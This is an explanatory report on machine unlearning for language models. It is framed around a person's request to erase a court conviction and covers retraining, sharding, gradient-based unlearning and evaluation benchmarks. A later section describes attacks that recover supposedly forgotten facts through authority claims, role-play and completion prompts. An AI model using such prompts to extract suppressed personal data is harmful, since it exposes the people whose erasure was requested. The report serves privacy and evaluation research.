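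But the definition covers only the documents the developer deleted. Retraining without those 1,788 documents is exact unlearning of them, but the other 212 still influence the model. Liu and colleagues argue that any definition of training-set membership should match the consequences people care about. For Vos, that consequence is a chatbot revealing his conviction to someone, whichever document the information came from.

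Retraining a large model also takes a lot of computing time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3 model, and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 66 days. The developer would then have to turn the raw model into a chatbot again and repeat its safety tests. Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, calls retraining impractical for large language models because their training may take months. Shrishak agrees about large models but says retraining works well for small ones.

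The GDPR's deadline of one month, or three at most, would leave hardly any time for a run like that, even if Vos's were the only request. Whether the law requires retraining at all depends on the data protection authorities.

### Retraining only part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning. The developer divides the dataset into parts called shards, placing each document in only one shard, and trains a separate model on each. The system combines the outputs of all the models, for instance by majority vote. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model for that document's shard.

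The method can save more time by dividing each shard into slices. The developer adds the slices one at a time during training and saves the weights before each addition. To remove a document, the developer can then restart from the weights saved just before adding the slice that contained it.

On simple tasks, the time SISA saved was worth the small loss of accuracy. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining for eight removals from a dataset of shopping records, and it lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.4 times as fast for 39 removals, and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, which may be too little for a hard task.

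For someone in Vos's position, duplication removes the benefit of sharding. If each copy of a document is placed at random in one of 20 shards, the chance that it misses a given shard is 0.95, and the chance that all k copies miss that shard is 0.95ᵏ. The average number of shards that contain at least one copy is therefore 20(1 − 0.95ᵏ).

| Copies to remove | Shards to retrain, on average (out of 20) |
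|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | about 8 |
| 50 | about 18.5 |
| 1,788 | 20 |

Bourtoule and colleagues' formula for a batch of requests contains the same expression. They found that the benefit of sharding disappears once removals exceed about three times the number of shards, or about 60 removals for 20 shards. Their analysis treats each request as the removal of one data point, so Vos's single request counts as 1,788.

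Slices don't help the developer either. If 1,788 copies are at random positions in the training order, the first will appear on average after less than 0.1% of the data, so the developer would have to restart training from almost the beginning. The same is true of the ordinary checkpoints developers save during training.

Adding shards doesn't solve the problem. The developer would need about 2,600 shards for half of them to contain none of the 1,788 scattered documents. In a dataset of 40 billion documents, each shard would hold roughly 15 million, and the system would have to run 2,600 weak models to answer a question. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer can't apply such methods to a model already trained in the ordinary way, and that they are very expensive at the scale of generative AI.

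Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by starting from a model already trained on public data and using shards only for the later training. With 10 shards, one measure of accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. This method could suit a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages. But Vos's data came from the public web, so it would most likely have been used to train the starting model, which the shards don't cover.

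#### Putting the copies in one shard

The developer could avoid scattering the copies in the first place. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting data that people are likely to want removed into a few small shards. They simulated three countries whose residents make requests at different rates, and grouped the data by those rates. This reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) describes a variant that puts such data into the last slices, so that less training has to be redone. Shrishak also suggests putting the data most likely to attract requests together in one shard, provided the developer has separated personal from non-personal data.

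For Vos, the most practical version would be to group documents that resemble each other. Before training, the developer could run its deduplication software and put each cluster of near-copies into one shard, without needing to know who will make a request. That might bring most of the 1,700 exact and edited copies together. But the 150 retellings that the search later finds share too little wording to form a cluster, so they would still be scattered across practically all 20 shards.

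Grouping by person would deal with the retellings, but the developer would have to identify everyone in the dataset before training, which means repeating the search for Vos for millions of people who haven't requested erasure. A report about ten defendants would also belong in ten people's shards. Putting it in only one would split each of the other nine people's data across shards, while putting it in all ten would create nine more copies.

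A cruder alternative is to put all court reports into one shard. A request like Vos's would then mostly affect a single model, though the forum posts would still be in other shards. The other 19 models would have little training data about courts and could outvote the one trained on the reports. Bourtoule and colleagues also warn that grouping data this way could be unfair. People who get poor results from models may be more likely to ask for removal, and putting their data together could make the system's predictions about them worse.

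### Facts that no document states

Bogen and colleagues argue that developers can remove only information that the training data openly contains, which limits even a perfect search. Training also teaches a model patterns that run across many documents, and a developer can't remove such a pattern by deleting a particular document. They conclude that retraining cannot guarantee what a model will or won't output, and they put its usual description, the "gold standard", in quotation marks.

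Their clearest example is an image generator called CommonCanvas. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. But some of the images were people's own photographs with Mickey Mouse in them, and the model can still draw something that looks very much like him. A developer could remove more data, for example by deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue to stop a model from drawing Spiderman, but this would also remove a lot of data that has nothing to do with him.

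This argument is stronger for some personal facts than for others. Deleting every document about a person won't stop a model from guessing their nationality from their surname, but only by luck could it guess from the name Henrik Vos that he was convicted of insurance fraud in 2009. The main risk of inference in his case comes from the 50 implied copies, together with pages such as the club's committee list. The Hubble experiment with hints in chats suggests that this risk is small, though a user who supplies the missing connection could increase it. The retellings that the search misses therefore probably matter more for Vos than anything the model could infer.

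Bogen and colleagues also accept that removal may sometimes be enough. If a person complains that a company used their data without consent, deleting the data and retraining resolves that complaint, even if the model can still make inferences from other people's data. Vos's complaint is about both his data and what people can find out about him, and retraining addresses the second part less fully.

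### Effects on other people's data

Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, using GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. They inserted real email addresses from a public archive into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded every inserted address that appeared in its answers. After deleting those addresses from the data, they started again from the original model and fine-tuned it on the remaining data.

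The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but the new model produced others that the previous one had not. The researchers deleted those too and repeated the process. After four rounds, the same prompts produced no new addresses, though different prompts might have. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Retraining always changes a model a little, so some of this could have been chance. To check, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models without removing anything. In every comparison, the models trained after a removal revealed a greater number of distinct addresses. The researchers think the newly exposed addresses had been close to being revealed all along. They were already more predictable to the first model than the addresses that never appeared, and they came out once the more strongly memorised ones were gone.

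The effect is probably much weaker in Vos's case. The experiment removed a noticeable share of a small fine-tuning dataset, whereas 1,788 documents are a tiny part of 40 billion. Email addresses also resemble each other far more than news stories do. In another experiment, the same researchers found that some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text containing similar names. When they deleted the text with overlapping names, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped appearing. If anything similar happens with court reports, the people most exposed by Vos's removal would be those whose stories share wording with his, and a developer that checks the new model only for Vos wouldn't notice.

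### Waiting for the next model

Developers train new models regularly, so they could collect erasure requests and apply them all at the next scheduled run. Bogen and colleagues mention such batching as a way to reduce the number of retraining runs. The additional cost would then come mostly from searching, which costs little compared with training. Shrishak describes a related policy in which a developer trains a model with differential privacy, then retires and retrains it once enough requests have accumulated.

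Batching is the most realistic form of exact unlearning for a large model, but Vos has to wait. If the developer trains a new model once a year and requests arrive at random times, the average wait is six months before training starts, plus the time it takes to train and test the model. The old model stays in use in the meantime, and perhaps for years afterwards if customers have built products on it. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

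The next run must also start from scratch. If the developer saves money by continuing to train last year's weights on new data, the new model inherits whatever the old one learned about Vos, even if every copy has been removed from the new dataset.

The new dataset may not stay clean, because the next crawl will bring back the newspaper's page and any copies made since. So the developer has to repeat the search for every new batch of data, with the same error rates, for as long as it trains models. The record it keeps of Vos for these searches will make it easy to find the newspaper's story, but not next year's podcast transcript about local fraud cases.

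Old web snapshots are another source of copies. CommonPool draws on web archives from 2014 to 2022, and Hong and colleagues note that many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only later. A newspaper that blocks crawlers today does not remove its pages from existing snapshots. CommonPool's creators distribute a list of links and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. People had downloaded the CommonPool family of datasets over two million times by the time of the audit.

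LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of this kind, shows how little such an arrangement can offer the person concerned. Someone found their medical records in it and asked for them to be removed, but one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. The website's owner could take the images down, but any copies people had already downloaded would remain.

When Borkar and colleagues added more email addresses to the training data and fine-tuned again, the model revealed more of the original addresses in 41 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the number revealed rose more than sevenfold. A check that finds no trace of Vos in this year's model is therefore weak evidence about next year's, even if the number of documents about him stays the same.

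Synthetic data, which is text that software generates for training, can multiply whatever the search missed. *K2-Horizon* lists synthetic data among the ways in which test questions get back into a training set, along with web pages that quote them and public datasets that include them. A fact about Vos could return in the same ways. If one of the 12 remaining exact copies were among the source texts for a dataset like *MultiSynt/MT*, it could come back in dozens of languages, and a search for the original wording would find none of the translations. A developer might also use its old model to write practice questions and answers for the new one. Because the old model still contains information about the conviction, its output could put that information back into the training data even if nobody crawled the newspaper's page again.

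## Can a trained model be made to unlearn a fact it saw many times?

Instead of retraining from scratch, the developer could use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model's weights through a short period of further training to weaken what it learned from chosen examples. This needs far less computation than a new training run. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like the reference model, one trained without those examples, but the method can't guarantee this. A fact the model saw many times is also harder to remove than one it saw rarely.

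### The objective

The developer first puts together a forget set and a retain set. For Vos, the forget set could be the 1,788 documents that the search found, or questions and answers such as "What was Henrik Vos convicted of? Insurance fraud." The retain set holds text that the model should handle as before, such as pages about the dentist, other court reports and general writing. The training program then minimises a sum of two losses:

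L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget falls as the model becomes less likely to give the forget-set answers. L_retain is usually the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model predicts the retain set well. α sets how much L_retain counts relative to L_forget. Some methods also penalise moving the weights far from their original values, according to a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

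If the retain weight α is too small, the update damages unrelated knowledge, and if it is too large, the conviction stays in the model. But the two aims don't always conflict. Xu and colleagues describe a test on invented authors in which raising α at first improved both forgetting and general performance, and only further increases weakened forgetting.

### How the methods work

The methods differ mainly in L_forget. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so it lowers the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This factor is tiny when p is close to 1, so the early steps barely affect a well-learned fact. As p falls, the factor approaches 1 and stays there. The loss has no lower limit, so the updates continue long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and they change weights that other knowledge depends on.

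Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse and propose a loss that eases off. They adapted it from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it favour the one people preferred. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only rejected answers, which here means the answers in the forget set. It tracks the ratio r between the answer's current probability and its probability under the original model. The loss for one answer is

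(2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

where β is a setting, often 0.1. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). The multiplier is 1 at the start, when r is 1. It drops to 0.77 once the answer is 100 times less likely than before, and to 0.18 once it is ten billion times less likely, which is possible for a long answer because its probability is a product over many tokens. The push therefore fades, although slowly.

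SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO, doesn't need the original model for comparison. It uses the answer's average log-probability per token, so a long answer doesn't count as unlikely just because of its length. The multiplier depends on how likely the answer currently is, so SimNPO pushes slightly harder on answers to which the model assigns high probability. In principle, that should help with facts that appear often in the training data.

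Representation misdirection (RMU) changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. It trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, text from the forget set produces activations close to a fixed random list, while text from the retain set produces activations close to those of the original model. When someone asks about Vos, the later layers then receive mostly noise.

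Refusal training uses ordinary training to teach the model a new answer, "I don't know", to questions from the forget set. The new answer displaces the old one, making it less likely after those questions, but nothing in the loss targets the link between Vos and the conviction.

*SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025) classes gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU and refusal training as attempts to suppress it. It also cites recent findings that many of the removal methods may in practice only suppress knowledge.

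### Frequent facts are harder to unlearn

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether repetition makes unlearning harder. They generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, with details such as birthday, university and employer, and 60,000 questions and answers about them. Half of the people formed the retain set, and about a sixth each went into a high-count group, a low-count group and a group for measuring damage to other knowledge. The high-count biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest. The researchers reworded the sentences using templates, so these copies are more like the retellings of Vos's story than the exact reprints.

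The researchers trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million weights, on all the biographies but only the retain group's questions. The models learned to complete biographies with about 99% accuracy. They also correctly answered about 80% of the questions left out of training, so they could use a fact outside the sentence where they learned it.

Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn one attribute at a time, comparing gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training. They used only questions and answers for the unlearning, with the retain group's questions as the retain set. Afterwards they tested each model by asking the question ("Which company did she work for?") and by giving it the start of a biography to complete ("She built a career at...").

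Using gradient ascent to remove employers from the 20-million-weight model cut accuracy on the questions to below 20% for both the high-count and low-count groups. But the model still completed the high-count biographies about 20 percentage points more accurately than the low-count ones, a gap that a developer checking only the questions would have missed. SimNPO pushes slightly harder on confident answers, but it left a similar gap. Refusal training taught the model to answer questions with "I don't know", but its accuracy at completing biographies with the employer never fell below 98% for either group.

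The gap between the groups persisted in the larger models. These models also suppressed the answers to questions better but retained more of the biographies, which suggests that unlearning may work less well in commercial models with thousands of times as many weights.

The same researchers then tested unlearning on real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They collected national capitals, book authors and a mixed set of facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. They tried to make the model unlearn either 100 frequent or 100 infrequent facts from each collection. The median frequent fact was at least 100 times as common as the median infrequent one.

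For the same loss of general ability, the model retained the frequent facts better than the infrequent ones. In some runs, it still answered reworded questions about the frequent facts. In others, it stopped answering them but kept at least 99% of its starting score when judging whether stated answers were true or false. Both measures fell further for the infrequent facts in every experiment.

These results have limits. The models trained from scratch were tiny, and OLMo-7B is small by current standards. A country's capital is also a public fact linked to much other knowledge, so Beijing and the capital of Kiribati differ in more than frequency. The biographies avoid this problem, but their frequencies differ only tenfold, and training ran for 100 passes, so none was seen only once.

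The researchers also did not try to unlearn facts about as common as Vos's conviction. In OLMo's training data, "einsteinium" and "1952", the year they give for its discovery, appear together about 2,100 times, close to Vos's 2,000 documents. Facts in that range were in the middle group of the Wikipedia collection, and the researchers used that group only as a retain set. The results suggest that his conviction would be harder to unlearn than a fact with 200 copies and easier than one with 200,000, but they don't show by how much.

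Varied wording may also make a fact easier to unlearn. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on several paraphrases of a fact were easier to make forget it, perhaps because they had learned it separately from any particular sentence. The paper also reports that it was harder to make a model unlearn one fact from a passage that contained several, as most of the pages about Vos do.

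### Copies left in the retain set

The developer's search missed 212 of the 2,000 documents, so the developer treats them as ordinary data and may include some in the retain set. To preserve what the model knows about the dentist and other defendants, a careful developer will fill that set with pages about people called Henrik Vos and reports from the same court. Those pages are the most likely to include missed copies, whereas a random sample of a million documents from 40 billion would have about a 0.5% chance of including even one. If copies are included, the retain loss will reinforce the model's knowledge of the conviction, which the forget loss is meant to remove.

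A more basic problem is that an unlearning method might meet the standard for success without removing the fact. The reference model also trains on the 212 documents, so it may know about the conviction. If it does, a method that matched it perfectly would leave the fact in place. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning documents, explicitly requires a model to keep a fact when the developer removes only one of several documents that state it. That requirement is sensible when a publisher withdraws one article about a public event, but in Vos's case it would count the failure he complains about as a correct result.

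In their work on planted duplicates, Ye and colleagues also found that unlearning duplicated data can severely damage a model. This can happen when the duplicates contain features that much of the training set depends on. The model may no longer represent those features well, even though the other copies are still in the data. So the remaining copies can preserve the fact Vos wants removed without necessarily protecting the rest of the model.

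Vos can't solve this by supplying a better list. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, note that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song or book rarely knows which documents, quotations or near-duplicates support that behaviour. They tested ways to turn such a request into a forget set, the data to be unlearned. Sets built by searching for related text affected models very differently and didn't selectively suppress the requested works. A set chosen with knowledge of the test almost eliminated the requested passages, but also suppressed many passages nobody had asked to remove.

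### Unlearning that spreads to other records

An incomplete forget set may still affect some of the copies it omits. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on real personal data from about 500,000 emails that a US regulator made public after the energy company Enron collapsed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on these emails and some news articles, then gave each method only part of the personal records to unlearn (20% in the main test).

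The researchers asked the model for each person's details, then asked again after briefly fine-tuning it on 50 examples to see whether the information came back. The table gives the share of the listed records the model revealed. The last column gives its score on questions about news.

| Method | Revealed when asked | Revealed after brief fine-tuning | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
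| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| RMU | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Refusal training | 16.7% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
| Trained without the records | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

Gradient ascent and NPO almost stopped direct leaks, but most of the information was easy to recover, which Chen and colleagues call shallow forgetting. They found that activations before and after NPO hardly differed until layer 24 of 28. RMU changed earlier layers and came closest to the model trained without the records, but the model's score on news questions fell by more than two-thirds. Refusal training failed even the easiest test.

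Results for the 80% of records that the methods never received were almost identical to those for the listed ones. After gradient ascent, the model revealed 0.4% of the unlisted records when asked directly. The researchers traced this to the direction in which each record pushes the model's weights. The closer an unlisted record's direction was to that of the listed records, the more the model forgot it, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent. Whether two people had emailed each other made no difference.

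This is mildly encouraging for Vos. Unlike retraining, gradient ascent on the 1,788 documents might also weaken what the model learned from the other 212, because many of the documents push the weights in similar directions. But every question in the experiment took the form "Tell me the email address of [name]". The model may have learned to answer questions in that form badly, whoever they were about, and might still reveal the conviction to a user who asked about Vos in a different way.

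These records also entered the model through fine-tuning, whereas Vos's entered through the main training run. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared the two cases in models that handle images and text. During unlearning, the models lost knowledge of invented people and landmarks, added by fine-tuning, much faster than knowledge of real ones from the main training run. PrivUn's results may therefore make Vos's case look easier than it is.

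Chen and colleagues also propose a gentler version of RMU that moves the activations towards those of the model before it was fine-tuned on the private data, instead of towards a random list. In their test, this cut recovery after fine-tuning to 30–34% with no loss on news questions. A company that had fine-tuned a model on its customers' emails could use this method. Vos's developer can't, because his story was in the main training data and no earlier version of the finished model exists without it.

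### Adjusting for how well the model learned each example

Facts that appear often in the training data resist unlearning, so the obvious remedy is to apply stronger updates to them. Standard methods treat every example in roughly the same way. According to *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026), uniform updates are too weak for strongly memorised examples and too strong for weakly memorised ones.

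*FaLW* (2026) adjusts how strongly each example is unlearned as the process continues. It was designed for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and for forget sets in which some categories are much larger than others. The method compares the probability the model assigns to an example's label with the probabilities it assigns to unseen examples of the same category, and unlearns the example less strongly when these are similar. Applied to Vos, this would mean stopping once the model assigns a conviction no higher probability for him than for a stranger. That is a better target than zero, because a model that assigned zero probability only for Vos would still single him out.

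Another method, RUM, sorts the forget set by how strongly the model memorised each example and unlearns the low, medium and high groups in turn. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026), which tested RUM on image models, defines memorisation as the change in the model's prediction when that one example is left out of training. This measure fails for duplicates because leaving out one of 1,200 identical stories barely changes the prediction. Each copy would score near zero and fall in the low group, although the model may have memorised the story strongly. A developer would have to score all the copies together, which again requires finding them.

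Neither method uses the number of copies in a language model's training data. Vos's developer could at least treat that number as a warning. If the search finds 2,000 documents, getting the model to stop answering one question about him is only weak evidence of unlearning.

### Facts a model can work out again

A model can also reconstruct an unlearned fact from other facts it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter books. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The model can still infer this if it retains the fact that Arthur is the father of both. Deep unlearning is meant to remove the fact and prevent the model from inferring it.

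Ron and Ginny also have the same mother, Molly, so the model has two routes to the answer. With some invented confidence levels, its knowledge might look like this:

| Supporting fact | Model's confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.9 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.8 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.9 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.7 |

Each route needs both of its facts, so it is only as strong as the weaker one, which gives 0.8 through Arthur and 0.7 through Molly. Removing one fact from each route is enough to block the inference. Wang and colleagues choose the set of facts with the lowest total confidence, assuming that losing knowledge the model holds less firmly matters less. In this example, they remove the two facts about Ginny, which total 1.5, compared with 3.3 for all four. The model then can't infer that she is Ron's sister, but it also no longer knows who her parents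 are.

The idea comes from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), which built a test from 400 family relationships among 100 invented people, plus 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) extended the approach to real facts. For 200 facts that each model knew, it searched a large public database for supporting facts within three steps.

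Wang and colleagues tested their method on two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, with 100 Harry Potter facts that had many supporting routes. They scored how thoroughly unlearning had broken those routes, from 0 to 1, and checked whether the models gave the same answers as before about nearby facts. These are the results for NPO on Gemma:

| What the researchers removed | Routes broken | Nearby answers unchanged |
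|---|---|---|
| The target facts only | 0.57 | 90% |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0% |
| The targets and the cheapest set of supporting facts | 0.70 | 90% |

Removing everything was thorough but useless, and Gemma's score on a separate reasoning test also fell to zero. The same treatment did less damage to Qwen, which gave unchanged answers to 65% of related questions. Choosing the least damaging set to remove avoided the worst harm to Gemma but left many of the routes to the fact intact.

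In Vos's case, the treasurer post and the rowing club's committee list form such a route. The developer could make the model forget that Vos was the treasurer, or that the treasurer received a suspended sentence. The second is better because it leaves his harmless history at the club intact. Deep unlearning probably still matters less for a conviction than for a family relationship, because few combinations of other facts imply a conviction. Few imply an email address either, which may be why forgetting in PrivUn didn't spread along the links between people.

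### Damage to other knowledge

Unlearning damages other knowledge when the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept push the model's weights in similar directions. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured this overlap and found that it was high in ordinarily trained models, where unlearning damaged a lot of other knowledge. Unlearning was more selective in models trained far beyond the point of fitting their data, because the two sets pushed the weights in more independent directions.

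Kazdan and colleagues found that texts with the same meaning push the weights of more capable models in similar directions, which suggests that unlearning the newspaper's story could also weaken the retellings. But reports about other people's insurance fraud are also similar in meaning to the story, so unlearning it could weaken those too. The model could also lose facts about the dentist, since every forget example that begins with "Henrik Vos" changes how the model continues that name.

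The damage doesn't always appear in the usual tests. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment with employers, accuracy on questions about people outside the forget set fell by about 25%, while completion of their biographies fell by only 10%. OLMo-7B also became worse at answering questions, but its scores on shortened versions of two common multiple-choice benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would miss the loss. While choosing settings for OLMo, the researchers saw the model collapse more often than forget effectively.

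More aggressive unlearning usually makes the model worse overall. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that larger update steps generally lowered accuracy on the forget set but destroyed the model's usefulness. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison in which the unlearning method RMU suppressed memorised text more than another method, SimNPO, but SimNPO ranked higher once the score also counted privacy and general ability.

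Unlearning also does more harm to a model as the amount to be removed grows. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), which studied models that handle images and text, raised the share of data to be forgotten from 5% to 20%. Under every method, the models forgot more but lost general ability. One measure of hidden memorisation also rose, which suggests that the stronger unlearning was masking knowledge instead of removing it.

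In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen, the average score for breaking the supporting routes fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Part of the drop may be because their search probably found fewer of the routes to the added facts. Even so, 200 facts is few for a developer that receives erasure requests from the public, and each person may want several facts removed.

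Requests also arrive over months, so the developer would have to repeat the unlearning on a model it has already altered. Xu and colleagues warn that later updates can restore what earlier ones removed, and that a steady average score across requests doesn't show that the earlier removals lasted. After each new batch, the developer would need to retest the removals for Vos and everyone else whose request it had already processed.

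## How can anyone tell whether the model has forgotten?

Suppose the developer applies one of these methods, asks the chatbot what Henrik Vos was convicted of, and gets the reply "I don't know." The fact may be gone from the weights, or the model may only have learned to avoid answering that form of question. To find out which, the developer needs harder questions and something to compare the answers with.

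### Three models to compare

A good test puts the same questions to three models. The untreated model, from before unlearning, shows how much there was to forget. The treated model shows how much of that still comes out. The reference model, which never trained on the forget set, shows how often a model gets the answer right by guessing. If each model's score is its share of correct answers, the fraction of the learned knowledge that remains is roughly

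(treated − reference) / (untreated − reference).

Suppose the untreated model scores 90% and the treated model 50%. If the reference model also scores 50%, nothing learned from the forget set remains, even though the treated model still gets half the answers right. If the reference model scores only 10%, half of the learned knowledge is still there.

Vos's developer has the first two models but not the third. To get the third, it would have to retrain from scratch, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Researchers get round this by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, because fine-tuning takes little compute and they can repeat it with some of the facts left out.

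### TOFU and forget quality

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a widely used test of this kind. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference model is another copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

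The main score starts from a truth ratio for each question. One question asks which genre an author called Carmen Montenegro writes in. The test takes the probability the model gives to a reworded correct answer (historical fiction) and to five wrong answers built on the same template (romance, for example), and adjusts each for length. The truth ratio is

average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the correct answer.

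If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones an average of 0.12, the ratio of wrong to correct is 0.2, a sign that the model has retained the fact. A model that hasn't should have a ratio nearer 1. The test uses a reworded version of the correct answer because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording.

Forget quality then compares the treated model's ratios on the forget set with the reference model's. It is the p-value from a standard statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions and calculates the probability of a gap at least that wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two models, while a value below 0.05 means it detects one.

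A high p-value is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks, especially when the test uses few questions. With the 40 questions about two authors, the widest gap has to reach about 30 percentage points before the p-value drops below 0.05. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, about 10 points is enough.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the two-author forget set. Some did on the larger sets, but the resulting models were unusable, and some produced gibberish. TOFU therefore also scores model utility, using questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) adapts the test to requests that arrive one after another. It calculates forget quality over all the requests so far, so the score falls if previously deleted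 information resurfaces.

### Recovering answers from models that pass

Newer methods score far better on TOFU. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026) tested six of them on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Two leave the weights unchanged and steer the model through its input. Their forget quality fell from 0.27 and 0.41 with two authors to forget to below 0.01 with twenty. The other four change the weights, and the researchers then attacked those models with prompts designed to recover the answers. One of the four, AltPO, penalises the original answer, as NPO does, and also rewards a plausible alternative.

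| Method | Forget quality, two authors | Successful recovery attempts |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

For the attack, a second language model presented each question in eight ways, for instance by claiming some authority, asking the model to play a role, or giving it a text to complete. It revised and retried the attempts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. Even a plain request for a full factual answer based on the training data succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases.

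Microsoft Research's summary *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026) describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The gap was much smaller when the researchers translated the questions into seven other languages, which produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases. But they measured leaks by word overlap, which may miss a correct answer in another language.

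The attack test covered only two authors, 40 questions and one model, and the 0.2 threshold is low. A human checker who couldn't see the scores reviewed ten replies and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Two of the three disagreements were false alarms, including a reply that scored 0.739 after the model made up occupations for an author's parents. In the third, the reply revealed the correct answer but scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Ten hand-picked cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

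Gupta and colleagues also found that the judge's scores closely tracked word overlap with the correct answers, with a correlation of 0.924 across 1,280 replies. This gives only limited reassurance that the judge is accurate, because a false answer can share most of its words with the true one. For example, "His father was an architect" and "His father was a florist" differ only in the occupation.

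### How much of the leakage is guesswork

The study's main example is a SimNPO model with a forget quality of 0.999 that still correctly gave the birthplace of an author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, as Kuwait City. A model that had never seen his biography could easily have guessed the same answer from his name.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers tested an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 20 TOFU authors, and another language model judged whether each reply revealed something specific that the question didn't give away. The judge flagged leaks in the reference model's replies to 23.75% of the direct questions, although the reference model had never trained on those authors. When asked how Baku had inspired a writer from there, for example, the reference model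 mentioned the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere, which is nearly what the invented biography said.

The researchers also asked indirect questions that left out the author's name, such as what the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books does for a living.

| Model | Leaked, direct questions | Leaked, indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 98.25% | 15.60% |
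| Reference model | 23.75% | 3.60% |
| NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% |
| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |

RMU looks like the better of the two methods when only direct questions are asked. On indirect questions, the formula above gives (14.55 − 3.60) / (15.60 − 3.60), so about 91% of the learned knowledge remained after RMU. NPO leaked less than the reference model on both kinds of question, but it damaged the model. The model's score on authors it was supposed to remember fell from 0.995 to 0.486.

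A model never trained on data about an author would still sometimes guess correctly about them, so a leak rate below the reference model's isn't a sign of better forgetting. A model that almost never guesses correctly is probably refusing to answer or producing nonsense. Kim and colleagues nevertheless argue that the lowest possible leakage is the more practical aim. Vos might agree, since he wants the chatbot to stop revealing his conviction, but meeting that standard doesn't show that the information is gone from the weights.

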